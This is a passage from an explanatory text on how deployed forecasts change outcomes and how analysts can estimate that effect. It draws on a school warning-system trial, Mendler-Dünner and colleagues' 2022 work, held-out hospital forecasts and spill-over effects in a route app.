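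Researchers have tested a similar warning system by randomising whole schools. *Getting Students on Track for Graduation* (2017), a report from the Institute of Education Sciences, covers the first year of the trial, which included 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students. Schools with the system had fewer students who were chronically absent and fewer who failed a course. The trial detected no effect on other signs that students might not graduate on time, and a year was too short to measure graduation. According to the report, reducing absence and course failure may not raise graduation rates, because the evidence linking them to graduation is only correlational.

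### Learning from records of forecasts in use

An analyst who can't run an experiment may still learn how forecasts affect outcomes from existing records, if those records include the forecasts people saw. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study a simple approach in which a second model is trained to predict the outcome from a person's features and the forecast they received. The analyst can then enter a different forecast and see how the predicted outcome changes.

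Researchers usually can't estimate a forecast's effect from past records, because most models always give the same forecast to people with the same features. If every student with 20 absences gets a score of 60, researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of the absences from the effect of the score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of the forecast can't be recovered in this situation without further assumptions, and they identify three conditions under which it can.

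An operator may add random noise to forecasts, for example to protect privacy. People with the same features then receive different forecasts, and the analyst can compare their outcomes to estimate the forecasts' effect. The results apply to any new model whose forecast for each person is within the range that the old model could have given.

We can estimate how much a forecast changes outcomes when the forecasting model is more complex than the real relationship. Suppose that without forecasts the outcome would change linearly with a feature x, but the forecast is x + 0.5x². If the recorded outcomes include a −0.1x² term, it must come from the forecast, so each one-unit increase in the forecast lowers the outcome by 0.2. This calculation assumes that the original relationship is linear and that the forecast adds an effect proportional to its value. If the original relationship were also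 curved, the estimate would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from the same records.

When forecasts come in categories, as in Wisconsin, a small change in a feature can move someone from one label to another. Any jump in the outcome at that cut-off is evidence that the label had an effect. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the analyst has to assume the label has the same effect on everyone.

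Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census records with simulated feedback. When one of the three conditions held, the second model predicted outcomes under a new forecaster about as well as a model trained on the new forecaster's own data. When none held, including the forecast made predictions worse, because the second model attributed to the forecast everything that the features explained. An analyst should check the conditions before using the method, since a good fit to the old records doesn't show that they hold.

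The Wisconsin researchers tried a version of this test. The state refitted its models every year, so similar students in different years received slightly different scores. Adding the scores to a model that already included the students' features raised the share of variance it explained from 18.3% to 18.4%, so the test found no evidence that the scores had an effect. But the researchers acknowledge that the scores may not have varied enough between years for the test to detect an effect.

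### Held-out groups

An operator can also calculate forecasts for everyone but withhold some from the people who would act on them. The outcomes of this held-out group show what would happen without the forecasts. Records from before deployment show this too at first, but they become outdated as patients, schools or markets change for other reasons. An analyst can also use the held-out group to refit the model without building the model's own influence into the new estimates.

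On the hospital ward, withholding forecasts would lead to more returns, because follow-up visits prevented ten returns for every 100 frail patients with a forecast of 70%. If the hospital withholds the forecasts of 100 frail patients out of 1,000, about ten more of them will return. The hospital could then estimate g at around 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.98. Withholding half of the forecasts would narrow the interval to between 0.2 and 0.8, but would lead to about 50 more returns.

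Withholding forecasts is hard to justify when they clearly save lives. It is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help, or when a hospital has too few staff to help everyone. If nurses can visit only half of the frail patients, and those patients all have the same forecast, drawing lots prevents as many returns to hospital as any other way of choosing and also lets the hospital measure the effect of the visits. Schools with too few counsellors could draw lots among students near the cut-off.

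In other settings, operators may have no acceptable way to vary forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation doesn't allow. Doctors can't give random prognoses after a cardiac arrest, so researchers must rely on patients who stayed on life support anyway.

### Effects that small trials miss

Suppose the operator of the route app tests it on 1% of road A's drivers, who switch to B and save 4.8 minutes each. If all of A's drivers switched, B would become 15 minutes slower than A. The trial correctly measured the benefit to a few drivers, but it doesn't justify giving the app to everyone on A, because too few drivers switched to cause that congestion.

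Making the trial larger doesn't solve this if app users and other drivers share the same roads. Both groups then experience the same congestion, so comparing them can't show how much of it the app caused. The same problem arises when investors trade at the same prices or students compete for the same counsellor. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call these *spill-over effects* and warn that changing one person's forecast can have a different effect from deploying a new model for everyone.

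The trial therefore has to vary adoption for whole groups that don't affect one another, such as cities or schools. This makes the trial much less precise, because randomising 73 schools gives 73 units to compare, however many students they teach. A single national market or road network can't be split, so the operator would have to switch the forecasts on and off over time. This method only reveals effects that appear and fade quickly.

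Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually and staying close to forecasts whose effects the analyst has already observed. The same approach works for adoption. The route app's operator could expand the app from 1% of A's drivers to 5%, then 10%, then 20%, comparing travel times with and without the app at each step. At 20%, the average trip would take as long as it did at 5%, and the operator would know to stop before a quarter of the drivers had switched.
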